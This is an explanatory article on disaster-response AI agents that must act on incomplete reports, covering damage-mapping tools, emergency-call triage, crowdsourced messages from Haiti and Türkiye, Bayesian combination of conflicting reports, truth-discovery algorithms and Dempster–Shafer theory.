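# Disaster-response agents that must act on incomplete and unreliable reports

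## What is a disaster-response agent, and what must it decide?

A disaster-response agent is software that takes in reports about an emergency, such as an earthquake, flood or fire, and chooses actions, with or without a person's approval. Suppose a river gauge above a town has risen by a metre in two hours. A few social-media posts show water in a street near the river, and nobody answers the phone at a care home there. The ground floor may already be flooding, with the staff too busy to pick up. Or the posts may show last year's flood, and the phone line may have an ordinary fault. The agent, or a duty officer in its place, has to choose what to do before anyone knows which explanation is right.

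The agent works in a cycle of taking in reports, estimating the situation, choosing an action and observing the result, which becomes a new report. On the first pass, it might estimate that the street is probably under water but not know the state of the care home, and so ring the night manager's mobile phone. If she says staff are carrying residents upstairs, the agent has a field report (information from a person on the scene or in contact with it) and starts the second pass with a much better estimate. If she does not answer, the agent faces the same choice with a hardly improved estimate and less time, because the river has kept rising.

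The possible actions differ in how hard they are to undo. The table lists them in that order, with the easiest first.

| Action | In the example | What it takes to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | Mark the care home on the duty officer's screen | Remove the mark |
| Ask | Ring the night manager, or message the people who posted | Nothing, though the call takes up someone's time |
| Send a drone | Fly over the street | Recall it; the flight time is gone |
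| Dispatch a crew | Send a boat team to the care home | Turn the team round; another caller may have waited meanwhile |
| Warn the public | Send a message to every phone in the district | Send a correction, which some people will miss or disbelieve |
| Order an evacuation | Move everyone out of the district | Bring people back; injuries during the move are permanent |

The case for requiring a person's approval gets stronger towards the bottom of the table. Waiting has no fixed place in the table because its consequences depend on the situation. It does almost no harm while the river is steady, but it may be the hardest choice to undo if the water is about to reach the bedrooms.

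### Errors, probabilities and abstention

A false alarm is acting on a danger that does not exist, such as sending the boat team to a dry street. A miss is failing to act on a real danger, or acting too late. An agent that demands more evidence before acting will have fewer false alarms but more misses. To reduce both, it needs better information or a better way of using what it has.

Probabilities make the choice more exact. In this invented example, the river has stood at tonight's level on 50 evenings, and water entered the street on 5 of them. The prior probability of a flooded street, before the agent considers any posts, is therefore 5 in 50, or 10%. Posts showing water in that street appeared on 4 of the 5 flood evenings, and on 3 of the 45 dry evenings because people shared old pictures or named the wrong street. That makes 7 evenings with such posts, 4 of them with a real flood.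 The posterior probability, after the agent takes the posts into account, is therefore 4 in 7, or about 57%. The posts raise the probability of a flood almost sixfold, but there is still about a 43% chance that the street is dry.

Calibration is how closely an agent's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If an agent gives a street a 57% chance of flooding on many evenings, the street should flood on about 57% of them. An agent that gave 90% on those evenings would be badly calibrated, and a dispatcher who trusted it would send out too many boats.

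Abstention means withholding an action and saying so, by asking, waiting or handing over to a person. The agent must say so because a duty officer who sees no alert cannot otherwise tell whether it has good evidence that the care home is safe or no evidence at all. *What deploying AI in humanitarian response teaches us in practice* (Utkar, 2026), written for Omdena, a company that builds AI tools for aid work, describes this confusion in real deployments. It reports that forecasting tools sometimes rated districts with poor data as safer than conditions on the ground suggested, and that in several instances those districts were also the most vulnerable. Analysts learned to mark them for closer review.

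### Maps of damaged buildings

The best-documented AI systems in disaster work only estimate which buildings are damaged, using satellite or drone images, and people decide where to send help.

HASTE, a web platform from Microsoft's AI for Good Research Lab, assesses building damage from satellite images taken after a disaster. Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues (2026) explain in *HASTE* that a model trained on past disasters loses accuracy on a new one, so the platform trains a new model for each scene. An analyst outlines some intact and some damaged buildings, and the software fits a small model to that image and uses it to score the rest. One round of labelling, training and review takes an hour or two. In a quicker version, the analyst clicks on a handful of buildings and the software rescores the others in view within seconds. The analyst can then check a sample by eye, and HASTE uses the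 results to calculate error rates and a margin of uncertainty for the damage total.

The lab says HASTE and its predecessors have supported the response to 31 events since early 2023. After Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica in October 2025, cloud hid 65,000 of the 110,000 building outlines in the satellite images of Black River. The lab marked those buildings as unknown on the map it released, which is abstention as defined above. It estimated that 31,000 buildings larger than 50 square metres were damaged, with a 95% confidence interval of 26,000 to 37,000.

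Missed damage appears to be the main weakness. Robinson and colleagues cite an outside check by Ramachandran, Yadav and Schroeder, who compared the lab's map of the 2023 earthquakes in Turkey with the actual condition of health facilities. The map correctly cleared 94% of the undamaged facilities but caught only 43% of the damaged ones, so responders could not safely assume that unflagged facilities were undamaged. The map missed damage partly because the method does not count rubble outside a building's outline. The lab therefore offers the maps for setting priorities and does not claim that they can replace checks on the ground.

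The World Food Programme developed a similar tool, SKAI, with Google Research. In *AI from Google Research and UN boosts humanitarian disaster response*, Bromley, Jauer and Matias describe how analysts use it at the UN Satellite Centre, which supplies damage maps to aid agencies. A general model first marks the areas that look worst hit. Experts label a sample of buildings there, the software retrains on those labels and classifies the rest, and an expert corrects the output before the centre releases it. Across nine past emergencies, the tool let analysts cover seven times the area, and it cut the time to a first indication of damage to under a day. The three writers work for the UN and Google, so these are the developers' own results.

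The centre began using the tool in live operations in late 2025. UN Global Pulse, the UN innovation unit that leads the project, counts 11 activations in nine countries. For Hurricane Melissa, the tool scored more than 385,000 buildings, and its results had a similarity of 0.84 to 0.94 to maps made by hand, where 1 means identical. Experts made those maps by reading images, so both they and the software would miss damage that can't be seen from above.

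The World Food Programme claims on its project page that SKAI analysed 460,000 buildings after the 2025 earthquake in Myanmar and more than 300,000 after a cyclone in Sri Lanka the same year. For Hurricane Ian in 2022, it reports precision and recall of about 70% each, so roughly three in ten of the flagged buildings were not damaged, and SKAI's map left out roughly three in ten of the damaged ones. The charity GiveDirectly still used the map to open enrolment for cash aid within a week of landfall. The World Food Programme concedes that nobody extensively verified SKAI's effect on the response to the 2023 earthquake in Türkiye.

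Drone images show more detail than satellite images, but drones at recent disasters collected 47 to 369 gigabytes a day, more than specialists on the scene could transmit or interpret (Manzini, Perali and Murphy, *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response*, 2025). The researchers' group at Texas A&M University built CLARKE to classify damage in such images. During hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024, it assessed 415 buildings in about 18 minutes, and the researchers inspected every output before emergency managers received it. CLARKE did not choose where the drones flew. In Florida, the responsible agencies set the missions for their own purposes, according to the same team's *Challenges and Research Directions* (2025).

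A larger trial followed in May 2026, during an exercise run by Florida State University. Manzini, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment*, report that CLARKE needed an average of 3.5 minutes per mapped area, while uploading the images took about an hour. They call the building assessment mature, partly because it scored 0.834. The score amounts to the share of buildings that CLARKE labelled correctly, and it is weak evidence because only 31 of the 320 buildings had any damage, so a program that called every building intact could have scored about 0.90. The researchers themselves consider such exercises a good test of the workflow around the model but a poor test of the model itself.

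The road assessment did much worse. CLARKE marked 35% of the road length as damaged when about 5% was, and the researchers concluded that this part was not ready for use. A Texas A&M (2026) press release the following month still presented CLARKE as a tool for finding routes around damaged roads.

In the exercise, a data manager has to catch errors of this kind before the map goes out, because the emergency managers who receive it have no way to notice them. Manzini and colleagues want that data manager to be skilled in machine learning, and they plan to work on a function that lets CLARKE flag unfamiliar scenes itself. In tabletop exercises in Florida, emergency managers were open to working with 50% accuracy if the results came within a day, Manzini told an interviewer for Data-Smart City Solutions' *How AI Helps Cities Manage Disaster Response Data*. That may be reasonable for deciding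 which district to survey first, but it would be a poor basis for telling an ambulance that a road is open.

### Calls, messages and command centres

Utkar describes other programs that extract the place, urgency and kind of need from emails, situation reports and social-media updates, so that coordination staff find the relevant requests sooner. Informal phrasing, the variety of languages and misinformation lower their accuracy. The Indian Express describes a simpler tool, a web portal that matched the public's reports of missing people with official lists of the dead and injured after a recent disaster in Nepal.

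Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 42% of emergency call centres in the United States are using, piloting or evaluating AI. That figure includes centres that are only considering it. The 740 emergency-communications professionals surveyed wanted AI to start with routine work such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls.

New Orleans lets a tool separate urgent emergency calls from unimportant ones when many people ring about the same car crash. The tool can sort a call only when all operators are busy and the call comes from within 200 metres of a crash that someone has already reported (Tyler, 2026, *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies*). The head of the city's call service, quoted on the developer's own page, Carbyne's *Emergency Call Triage*, says the service needs the tool because it receives more than a million calls a year and has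 too few staff. The serious error here would be to miss an unrelated emergency, such as a caller having a heart attack in a house beside the crash.

The defence and technology contractor Leidos and the chipmaker NVIDIA have proposed something closer to a complete agent. NVIDIA's *Leidos Uses AI Agents to Cut Response Times and Boost Coordination* is a developer's account of C2AI, a team of software agents for a command centre. Some process camera feeds, emergency-call transcripts and radio traffic, while others manage resources, draft a response plan and handle dispatch. A human commander directs them through another agent.

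Leidos, the developer, illustrates the idea with an imagined gas explosion in a text reposted on SustainabilityHQ as *Agentic AI Aims to Cut Down Emergency Response Time When Disasters Strike*. The camera agent describes a partly collapsed building with no visible fire. When embers appear seconds later, the planning agent adds a fire truck to its plan and asks the commander to "Affirm plan or provide input for revision". The commander expects the fire to spread and improves the plan by ordering another engine and a ladder truck. Moments later, the fire is visible on five floors.

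C2AI is a prototype that Leidos developed and demonstrated with computer-generated scenes and synthetic emergency calls. Leidos describes it as still on the way to operational use. In the scenario, no caller is mistaken and no camera fails, so it gives no evidence of how the agents would handle a few doubtful posts and a care home that does not answer the phone. It is also unclear how much the agents could do unprompted. In Leidos's account, the commander approves each plan. NVIDIA claims that the agents can start coordinating through a messaging and mapping application to mobilise response teams, but does not say whether they need approval first.

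### Earthquake alerts

Earthquake warning systems already detect earthquakes and send alerts without human review. *How Google AI is reshaping global crisis resilience* (Matias and Brandt, 2026) describes Google's system, which uses the motion sensors in Android phones as a network of small seismometers. The phones detect an earthquake's first waves, which travel fastest and do less damage. Google's software estimates the epicentre and magnitude within seconds and sends alerts before the more destructive waves arrive. A person could not review the estimate in that time. ShakeAlert, the public system on the West Coast of the United States, also issues its alerts automatically.

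These systems therefore take one of the less reversible actions in the table on their own, while most systems that map damage or sort messages only advise. This is largely because they have less time. Google forecasts river floods up to seven days ahead and urban flash floods up to 24 hours ahead, which gives people time to check. Earthquake software also has a narrower task, because it works from one kind of signal and mainly decides whether to send an alert and to whom. For the care home, an agent would have perhaps half an hour to weigh a gauge reading, some pictures and an unanswered phone, and to choose among actions ranging from a mark on a screen to an evacuation.

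## What do sensors, social media and people on the scene report, and what do they miss?

The agent watching the river town has a gauge, a few social media posts and a phone number. The gauge measures one thing at one point, usually accurately. The posts show whatever people chose to photograph, often without a usable address. The night manager at the care home knows which residents cannot walk, but someone has to get through to her to find out. Any of these sources can also stop reporting, and the agent then has to work out why.

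### Sensors

A river gauge measures the height of the water at one spot. Forecasters use that height, the level of the banks and the record of earlier floods to infer whether a street is flooding. The inference fails if debris blocks a bridge or a drain backs up. Similarly, a seismometer records shaking, and people or software must estimate from it how many buildings fell.

Engineers record the position of a fixed sensor when they install it, so its location is rarely in doubt. Delays vary widely between types of sensor. Seismometer data can arrive within seconds. Many river gauges in the United States take a reading every 15 minutes but transmit only about once an hour, so a flash flood can reach a street between two transmissions. Satellite images usually take hours or days.

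A gap in coverage can be mistaken for a change on the ground. Al-Emadi, Imran and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Disaster Response and Displacement Monitoring*, counted vehicles in satellite images of 28 Syrian cities to track how people moved during the civil war. They had 1,818 images from 2009 to 2023, about four per city per year. The count for Aleppo dropped in September 2017 because the images covered less of the city. Software that received only the count would have reported that people were leaving. The researchers had no images of Idlib from the period in 2018 when families were returning. A network of phones, such as the one behind Google's earthquake alerts, has a similar gap wherever few people own a suitable phone.

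If a river gauge's modem fails, many displays keep showing the last value received, so a river that is rising fast looks steady. An agent therefore needs to know when each value was measured, and it has to treat old values as missing. Drift is harder to catch because no single reading looks wrong. The error grows by a few centimetres a month as silt fills a gauge's intake pipe or a pressure sensor ages. Technicians find it by comparing the gauge with its neighbours or with a measurement made by hand.

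A disaster can also destroy the sensors measuring it. In the July 2021 flood in Germany's Ahr valley, the river wrecked the gauge at Altenahr while the water was still rising. Sensors are most likely to fail where the damage is worst, so the remaining readings tend to come from the places that need the least help.

### Social-media posts

On social media, people can report things that no sensor is there to detect, such as a blocked stairwell or a shelter without blankets. Their posts can appear within seconds, but people who lose their signal may post hours later. Few posts include coordinates, so software usually has to look for a place name in the text.

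The earthquakes of 6 February 2023 killed at least 53,537 people in Türkiye and 8,476 in Syria. Within a month, the Qatar Computing Research Institute, working with the United Nations Development Programme, collected more than 94 million tweets and 3.6 million images. Only about 2 million of the tweets, roughly 2%, named a place such as a province or district. Even those were too vague for a rescue crew, because a district can contain a whole city.

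To test how well software could sort the located tweets, Al-Emadi and colleagues then labelled 500 by hand and compared a keyword search with Mistral NeMo, a multilingual language model. The table gives the model's results with the better set of instructions.

| Type of tweet | Tweets flagged by the model that were correct | Real cases the model found | Real cases the keywords found |
|---|---|---|---|
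| Report of a missing person | 52% | 99% | 2% |
| Request for or offer of shelter | 73% | 40% | 20% |
| General request for help | 55% | 48% | 24% |
| All three together | 54% | 72% | 13% |

The model was far better than the keywords at finding relevant tweets, but almost half of what it flagged was wrong, and it missed more than half of the general requests for help. The shelter category combines people who need a bed with people who are offering one, so a district with many such tweets might have a shortage or a surplus. The test included only 500 tweets, so the figures for each category are rough.

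Mistral NeMo came out in 2024, so these scores come from a later analysis of the 2023 tweets and don't measure what responders had in the first days. Al-Emadi and colleagues report that the resulting district maps helped the UN agency and others assess needs faster, but give no figures for decisions that changed. They recommend checking posts against other sources because of the high risk of false reports.

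Within hours of the first earthquake, a group of volunteer programmers in Türkiye began work on Afet Harita ("disaster map"), which tried to match reports to individual buildings. Survivors and their relatives were posting addresses, often as screenshots, so the software had to read the text in the image, pick out the address and convert it into a point on the map. An error at any of these steps can send a crew to the wrong street. A wrong building number is especially dangerous because the result looks as precise as a correct one.

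A request with a correct address can still be out of date. Someone who posts that their mother is trapped in a certain building has little reason to delete the post once a crew has pulled her out, and strangers may go on sharing it for days. Each copy has a new timestamp, so software that lists the newest posts first will put a finished rescue at the top. Copies also make one request look like many. To find out how many people a map of these requests helped, someone has to record which addresses crews visited and what they found there, because the number of points on the map doesn't measure this.

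Images have the same weakness, since a genuine photograph of an earlier flood may not show when it was taken. Fabricated images add to the problem, but an old picture shared by a worried neighbour is enough to mislead an agent.

### Field reports

Unlike a gauge or a photograph, a person on the scene can answer questions. A dispatcher can ask a caller which floor the water has reached and how many people are upstairs. If a dispatcher picks up, the information arrives at once. A call also usually gives a more accurate location than a social media post. US federal rules require mobile carriers to locate 80% of emergency calls to within 50 metres, though on a dense street that area may include several buildings.

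Callers can easily overload an emergency line, as when many people in New Orleans ring about the same car crash. Many callers pass on what a neighbour told them. A crew leader's radio message may describe a street as it was three hours earlier, when the crew left it. People tend to leave out the time and the source when they repeat a report, so the dispatcher can't tell a first-hand observation from a rumour without asking.

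The fullest record of field reports arriving by the thousand comes from Haiti, where a magnitude 7.0 earthquake on 12 January 2010 killed more than 230,000 people. The national emergency number stopped working, but engineers soon restored 70 to 80% of the mobile-phone masts. Haitian and international volunteers set up a free text-message number, 4636, within 48 hours, and radio stations announced it. Texts got through an overloaded network more reliably than calls. About 2,000 volunteers in the initiative, called Mission 4636, read the messages online, translated them from Haitian Creole, categorized them and marked each one's location on a map.

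The organisers count 80,000 messages, which the volunteers reduced to 45,000 unique, relevant reports. The other 35,000 were repeats or of no use to responders. Half of the messages reached responders, translated and mapped, in less than five minutes.

A text message does not contain the sender's location, so placing messages on the map quickly depended on people who knew Haiti. They recognised slang such as "Okap" for the city of Cap-Haïtien, and could click on the right spot on an unlabelled map. Students in Boston who did not speak Creole took a median of more than four hours to place a message, but points that Creole speakers had placed became significantly more accurate when the students corrected them. Responders usually tried to ring the sender back to confirm the location anyway.

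Those students, mainly from Tufts University, ran a separate public map on software from Ushahidi, an organisation that began by mapping reports of violence in Kenya. The map combined some 3,000 of the text messages with social media, news and emails. Dillingham (2013) analysed the map's 3,606 reports in *Exploring the Geographic Uncertainty Associated with Crowdsourced Crisis Information*. Each had a location in words and a point placed by a volunteer, but no record of how volunteers had altered the report or how credible it was. One entry, dated the morning after the earthquake, reports the collapse of the Karibe Hotel. The database lists it as approved but not verified, meaning someone had allowed it onto the map without confirming it, so an agent would be seriously mistaken to treat approved reports as true.

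*Crowdsourcing Crisis Information in Disaster-Affected Haiti* (United States Institute of Peace, 2010) describes checking and prioritising reports as the greatest difficulty, but judges the volunteers' improvised manual sorting to have been sufficient. Two students at the Tufts school that ran the map wrote it, and the errors in the data suggest a less favourable view. An independent review found that 36% of the reports it examined were in the wrong category. A later researcher who recoded the messages put the figure at about 50%, and at 73% for the more detailed subcategories.

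In the text-message project, the category "food distribution" was meant for places where aid agencies were handing out food, but volunteers more often used it for messages from people asking for food. A planner who relied on the label could have concluded that places short of food already had supplies. The organisers found 94% agreement among volunteers on emergencies after setting aside two badly defined categories. However, agreement does not guarantee accuracy, because volunteers who misread an instruction in the same way will agree on the wrong answer.

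It is harder to establish how much of this information responders used. The United States Institute of Peace found that responders on the ground soon began to use the map to direct resources. But according to a report quoted in Nieman Lab's *A year later, lessons for the media from the Haiti earthquake response* (2011), limited numbers of responders tried to use crowdsourced information, and they did not do so systematically. *Independent Evaluation of the Ushahidi Haiti Project* (Morrow, Mock and colleagues, 2011) set out to assess how widely organisations used the map in the first two weeks and whether it met real needs. Patrick Meier, who started the map, acknowledged in *Haiti*, on his blog iRevolutions, that the evaluation's findings were mixed.

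Mission 4636's organisers say the US military credited the messages with saving hundreds of lives, but the claim is second-hand and has no published count behind it. Two aid workers who passed early messages to search teams by hand knew of only one person rescued as a result. The organisers think the messages were most useful for directing food, water and medical supplies to groups of people outside the capital. They know of no emergency reported on social media in Haiti that led to a response.

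Credit is hard to assign because the same request often travelled by several routes. A clinic that had run out of diesel emailed a contact abroad, who put the request on the public map. An emergency manager then phoned to check it and passed it to officials. The clinic was soon grateful for a fast response, which the map's managers credited to the map and Mission 4636's organisers credited to the phone calls and emails. An agent that learns from past cases would need a log of the whole chain to know which source had helped.

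### Silence and uneven reporting

If no reports come from a district, there may be no damage. But the power may also be out, the phone masts may be down, the residents may be too busy digging to write, or nobody may be left to report. These explanations call for opposite responses, and the silence alone does not show which is true.

The agent can interpret a district's silence by comparing it with what the district normally sends. A neighbourhood that produces 300 posts on an ordinary evening and none after an earthquake has probably lost power or its network, or worse. Silence from a farming valley that never produces any posts gives the agent no new information. The agent can also check whether phones in the area still connect to a mast, or send a drone. Without such checks, it risks repeating the error of the forecasting tools that rated districts with poor data as safe.

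A large group in need may send few messages. After the earthquake in Haiti, three texts from different phones reported that a district near Carrefour, outside Port-au-Prince, had received no aid. The road there had been poor even before the earthquake. The World Food Programme later delivered supplies and found about 2,500 people. A system that ranked places by number of messages would have put the district near the bottom.

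Who can report depends on money, sex and infrastructure. At the time of the earthquake, 83% of Haitian men had a mobile phone, compared with 67% of women. Al-Emadi and colleagues left Syria out of their analysis of tweets after the 2023 earthquakes because there was too little social-media data from there. A map built from posts would have shown the disaster stopping at the Syrian border, although more than 8,000 people died in Syria.

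In an invented example, an agency divides 13 crews between two districts of 10,000 residents each, in proportion to the messages it receives. In the eastern district, 500 people need help and most phones work, so 200 of them send a message. In the western district, 3,000 people need help, but most phone masts are down and only 60 get a message out. The agency therefore sends 10 crews east and 3 west. Based on actual need, it would send about 2 east and 11 west. More messages of the same kind would not correct the error, because the western district's phones would still be down.

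Researchers disagreed about whether text messages sent after the Haiti earthquake showed where buildings were damaged. A team at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre compared the messages with damage maps made from satellite images and found that clusters of messages predicted where damaged buildings were concentrated. Ball, Klingner and Lum (2011) objected in *Crowdsourced data is not a substitute for real statistics* that an area with more buildings will have both more damaged buildings and more people sending texts. Lum rebuilt the data set as closely as she could, with about 1,650 messages and 33,000 damaged buildings. Once she accounted for how many buildings had stood in each place before the earthquake, the messages added little or nothing to the prediction. Places with more messages tended to have slightly fewer damaged buildings than their building density would suggest.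 Hardly anyone had sent a text from Saint Antoine, a damaged neighbourhood east of the National Palace.

Ball and colleagues suggest that people may have left the ruins before texting, perhaps for places where agencies were handing out aid. They conclude that a map of buildings from before the earthquake would have been a better guide to the damage than the messages were. They reported this in a blog post that was not peer reviewed and used a reconstructed data set. Their analysis also covers only damage, while most of the messages asked for food, water or medical help. Hungry people aren't necessarily where the most buildings fell, so the result doesn't show that the messages were a poor guide to where food should go.

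In the discussion below the post, a member of Ushahidi replied that no one had relied on crowdsourced data alone for critical decisions. Jim Fruchterman, the founder of Benetech, the non-profit that published the post, agreed that responders should not ignore texts any more than they would emergency calls. If a text says someone is trapped at an address, responders have good reason to check it. The dispute is about adding up such texts to decide which district is worst hit. The statisticians have the stronger case there, because a count of messages does not correct for the people who could not send one.

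An agency's own actions can also change the number of messages that come in. For a short time, a news agency's charitable foundation used the 4636 number to send out advice on sanitation and clean water. Many people thought they could ask questions through the service and wrote back. On one or two days, volunteers needed hours to separate these replies from reports of real needs. A program that tracked only the number of messages would have shown the emergency suddenly getting worse.

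After a 2010 training simulation with the Ushahidi software, the Harvard Humanitarian Initiative recommended that teams choose which reports to verify by priority and not solely by the number of duplicate messages. In the river town, one unanswered call to a care home could therefore deserve a check before forty posts about a flooded car park.

### Access to posts since 2023

Projects that collected tweets in 2023 relied on an interface that let software download them in bulk. On 2 February 2023, four days before the earthquakes, Twitter announced that it would end free access to this interface. It postponed the change after protests, some of them from developers working on the earthquake response, and introduced new paid plans that spring. The $100-a-month plan let software read 10,000 posts a month. The Qatar institute had collected more than 94 million in about a month, so a volunteer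 group could no longer afford to repeat such work at the scale of a national disaster.

Access to other platforms narrowed as well. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers used to follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Its replacement is open only to approved researchers. In the European Union, rules that took effect in October 2025 let vetted researchers apply for unpublished platform data, but only to study systemic risks, and a regulator must first approve each request. That procedure is far too slow for an agent that has half an hour to decide about a care home, though it may suit a study of last year's flood.

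The better-documented tools in live use in 2025 and 2026 mostly rely on sources other than social media. HASTE and SKAI use satellite images, and the triage tool in New Orleans uses emergency calls. Some aid organisations still feed social-media updates into their software.

A team at Texas A&M University has trained a language model on hand-labelled social media posts from several past disasters. It classifies each post by type of event, kind of humanitarian need and whether it contains useful information. The researchers plan to turn it into an agent that emergency staff can question during a disaster, according to Texas A&M University's *Researchers develop AI tool to improve crisis communication* (2026), but nobody has used it in an active disaster yet. It could help staff find a request for rescue among thousands of posts, but they would still have to establish whether the request was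 true, where it came from and whether someone had already answered it.

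## How can conflicting reports be combined into one estimate?

An agent can combine reports by working out how strongly each one favours a flood over no flood, and then multiplying the results. The strength of a report is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the report is if the event is real than if it is not. A ratio above 1 raises the probability of the event, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves it unchanged. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, then takes this form:

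posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of report 1 × likelihood ratio of report 2 × …

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not, so a probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9. For the street by the river, posts showing water were 12 times as likely on flood evenings as on dry ones (80% against about 7%). Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9 by 12 gives 12 to 9, or 57%, the same result as counting the evenings. The ratio is rough because there were so few evenings, and one more dry evening with misleading posts would cut it from 12 to 9.

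### Copied posts and double counting

In the care home example, again with invented numbers, the agent gives a 5% probability (odds of 1 to 19) that the building is flooding before any reports come in. The gauge reading has a likelihood ratio of 6, and three posts showing water at the entrance have a ratio of 3 each. The combined estimate depends heavily on how many of the three posters saw the water themselves.

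| Original observations behind the three posts | Calculation | Probability that the care home is flooding |
|---|---|---|
| None (gauge only) | 1/19 × 6 | 24% |
| One, copied twice | 1/19 × 6 × 3 | 49% |
| Two, one of them copied | 1/19 × 6 × 3 × 3 | 74% |
| Three | 1/19 × 6 × 3 × 3 × 3 | 90% |

If three posts show the same original picture, an agent that multiplies the odds by 3 for each post will report a 90% chance of flooding when the evidence supports 49%. Multiplying for each report is valid only if the reports are independent once we know whether the building is flooding, meaning that one report doesn't then help to predict another. Reports from two neighbours looking out of different windows nearly meet this condition, but reports from two people who heard the same radio bulletin don't, because they have a common cause (one original source or one fault behind several reports). Sensor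 reports can also have a common cause, such as a fault in a shared power supply.

Often the agent can't tell whether posts are copies. If it thinks copying is as likely as not, it can average the results for one original and for three, which gives about 69%. It can also look for shared mistakes, since independent witnesses often agree about what is true but seldom misspell a street the same way or give the same wrong house number.

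Contradictory reports go into the same formula. Suppose a delivery driver says the care home's car park is dry, and such a report is five times as likely if the building is not flooding as if it is, so its ratio is 0.2. The driver's report lowers the probability of flooding from 90% to 63% if the earlier posts were three independent ones, and from 49% to 16% if they were one post and two copies. The agent would probably act differently at 63% than at 16%, though whether to evacuate also depends on how much harm each error would do.

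### Learning which sources to trust

The likelihood ratios in these examples came from records or were assumed. A stranger's posts usually have no such records, and nobody can check them against the truth during the flood. Statisticians faced the same problem in medicine, where several people may record different answers about one patient. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate each observer's error rates even when the patient's true answer is unavailable. The procedure, expectation maximisation, which Dawid and Skene called slow but sure, alternates between estimating the true answers and estimating the observers' error rates.

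*On Truth Discovery in Social Sensing* (Wang, Kaplan and colleagues, 2012) adapted this idea to reports from the public. The method gives each source one rate for reporting a problem that exists and another for reporting a problem that does not. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the likelihood ratio of a report from that source. The computer starts with a rough guess that treats every source equally, then repeats two steps.

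1. It judges the claims. Using the current rates, it calculates the probability of each claim with Bayes' rule.
2. It judges the sources. Using those probabilities, it recalculates each source's two rates.

It stops when the numbers hardly change. In one set of simulations this took fewer than ten rounds.

As an example of the second step, suppose residents have reported on ten streets, and the current probabilities of flooding for the ten add up to 4, so the agent expects about four floods. One resident reported four streets, and the probabilities for those four add up to 3. She therefore seems to have reported 3 of the 4 expected floods, or 75%. Her remaining report counts as a false alarm on one of the 6 streets the agent expects to be dry, or about 17%. In the next round, the agent gives her reports a likelihood ratio of 75 to 17, or about 4.5.

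The method also uses her silence. She would stay silent about 25% of flooded streets and 83% of dry ones, so if she does not report a street, its odds of flooding are multiplied by 0.3. This is reasonable if she walks every street and has a working phone. If her phone mast is down, or she never goes to that part of town, the method still lowers the estimate for streets she could not have reported.

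Wang and colleagues tested the method in simulations with 2,000 claims, half of them true, and it generally estimated the sources' reliability more accurately than four earlier methods. They also simulated visitors reporting litter in a park with 1,500 possible locations. When enough people visited, the method missed around 20% less litter than competing methods. Simple vote counting generally did worst because it gives a careless visitor the same weight as a careful one. However, the simulated conditions helped the method, since every source in the first simulations was right at least half the time and 80% of the park visitors were reliable.

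To test the method on real data, the researchers collected more than 600,000 tweets from New York during Hurricane Irene in 2011. They removed retweets, grouped similar tweets into claims and picked the most credible tweet of each hour. These tweets included all ten events that the researchers had chosen from news coverage. This is weak evidence that the method would help a disaster-response agent. The collection lasted about a week, so well over a hundred tweets were picked, and the researchers did not report how many of the others were false. They also did not run a simple vote on the same tweets for comparison. The events were headline news, such as the president declaring New York a disaster area, whereas a dispatcher needs to know about particular buildings.

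### How a copying majority defeats the method

The method treats agreement between sources as evidence that they are reliable, with no outside check on whether their reports are true. This works as long as people agree mainly because they saw the same thing.

Suppose five of ten streets are flooded and three residents each report exactly those five, while seven accounts repeat one false list of the other five. With Wang and colleagues' starting guess for the sources and a prior of 50%, the first round gives each street on the false list a probability of about 97% and each flooded street about 32%. The second step then rates the seven accounts as excellent and the three residents as so poor that a report from them lowers the estimated probability of a flood. After one more round, the method gives the five flooded streets almost no chance of being flooded. A simple vote would also have chosen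 the wrong streets, but it would have shown the seven-to-three split.

Seven worried people who share one old picture have the same effect as seven malicious accounts. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they assume independent sources, and suggest either detecting copies and keeping only the original or grouping dependent sources and treating each group as one. If the agent spots all seven copies in this example, it counts them as one source against three and accepts the residents' reports. Removing retweets catches only labelled copies, so it misses screenshots and reworded messages. Checking a few facts, such as by calling someone on one of the disputed streets, would also help, because the method can hold those facts fixed however many copies contradict them.

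Even with honest, independent sources, the agent needs several reports from each one to judge its reliability. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) notes that reliability estimates may be inaccurate for sources that provide only one or two pieces of information, and describes a method that gives a confidence interval instead of a single score. Someone who posts once to say that his mother is trapped is such a source, so estimating reliability works better for crews, volunteers and sensors that report repeatedly. The survey also notes that reliability can mean different things in these models, such as the chance that a source tells the truth or the chance that it intends to. A caller who repeats a neighbour's rumour in good faith would score well on intention but badly on accuracy.

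The 2012 method ignores negative observations, according to the experimental comparison *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2014), so it would not count the driver's report of a dry car park. In *Maximum Likelihood Analysis of Conflicting Observations in Social Sensing*, Wang, Kaplan and Abdelzaher later extended the method to sources that contradict each other.

### Keeping "unknown" apart from "fifty-fifty"

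A 50% probability that a care home has flooded can mean that it flooded on half of a thousand similar evenings, or that the agent has no information. A duty officer would want to treat these cases differently. Dempster–Shafer theory distinguishes them by letting an agent assign some support to "flooded or not flooded" without dividing it between the two. Shafer (2016), in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, looks back on the book that launched the theory by building on the statistician Arthur Dempster's work on upper and lower probabilities.

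The agent divides 100% of its support among "flooding", "dry" and "flooding or dry". Support for "flooding or dry" is the undivided share, meaning "unknown". Belief in flooding is the support for "flooding" alone, and the plausibility of flooding is that belief plus the undivided share. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Evidence | Flooding | Dry | Undivided | Belief to plausibility of flooding |
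|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long records show floods on half of such evenings | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% to 50% |
| No information | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% to 100% |
| A post showing water, which the agent trusts at 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% to 100% |
| The same post, and a neighbour who says it is dry, whom the agent trusts at 40% | 37.5% | 25% | 37.5% | 37.5% to 75% |

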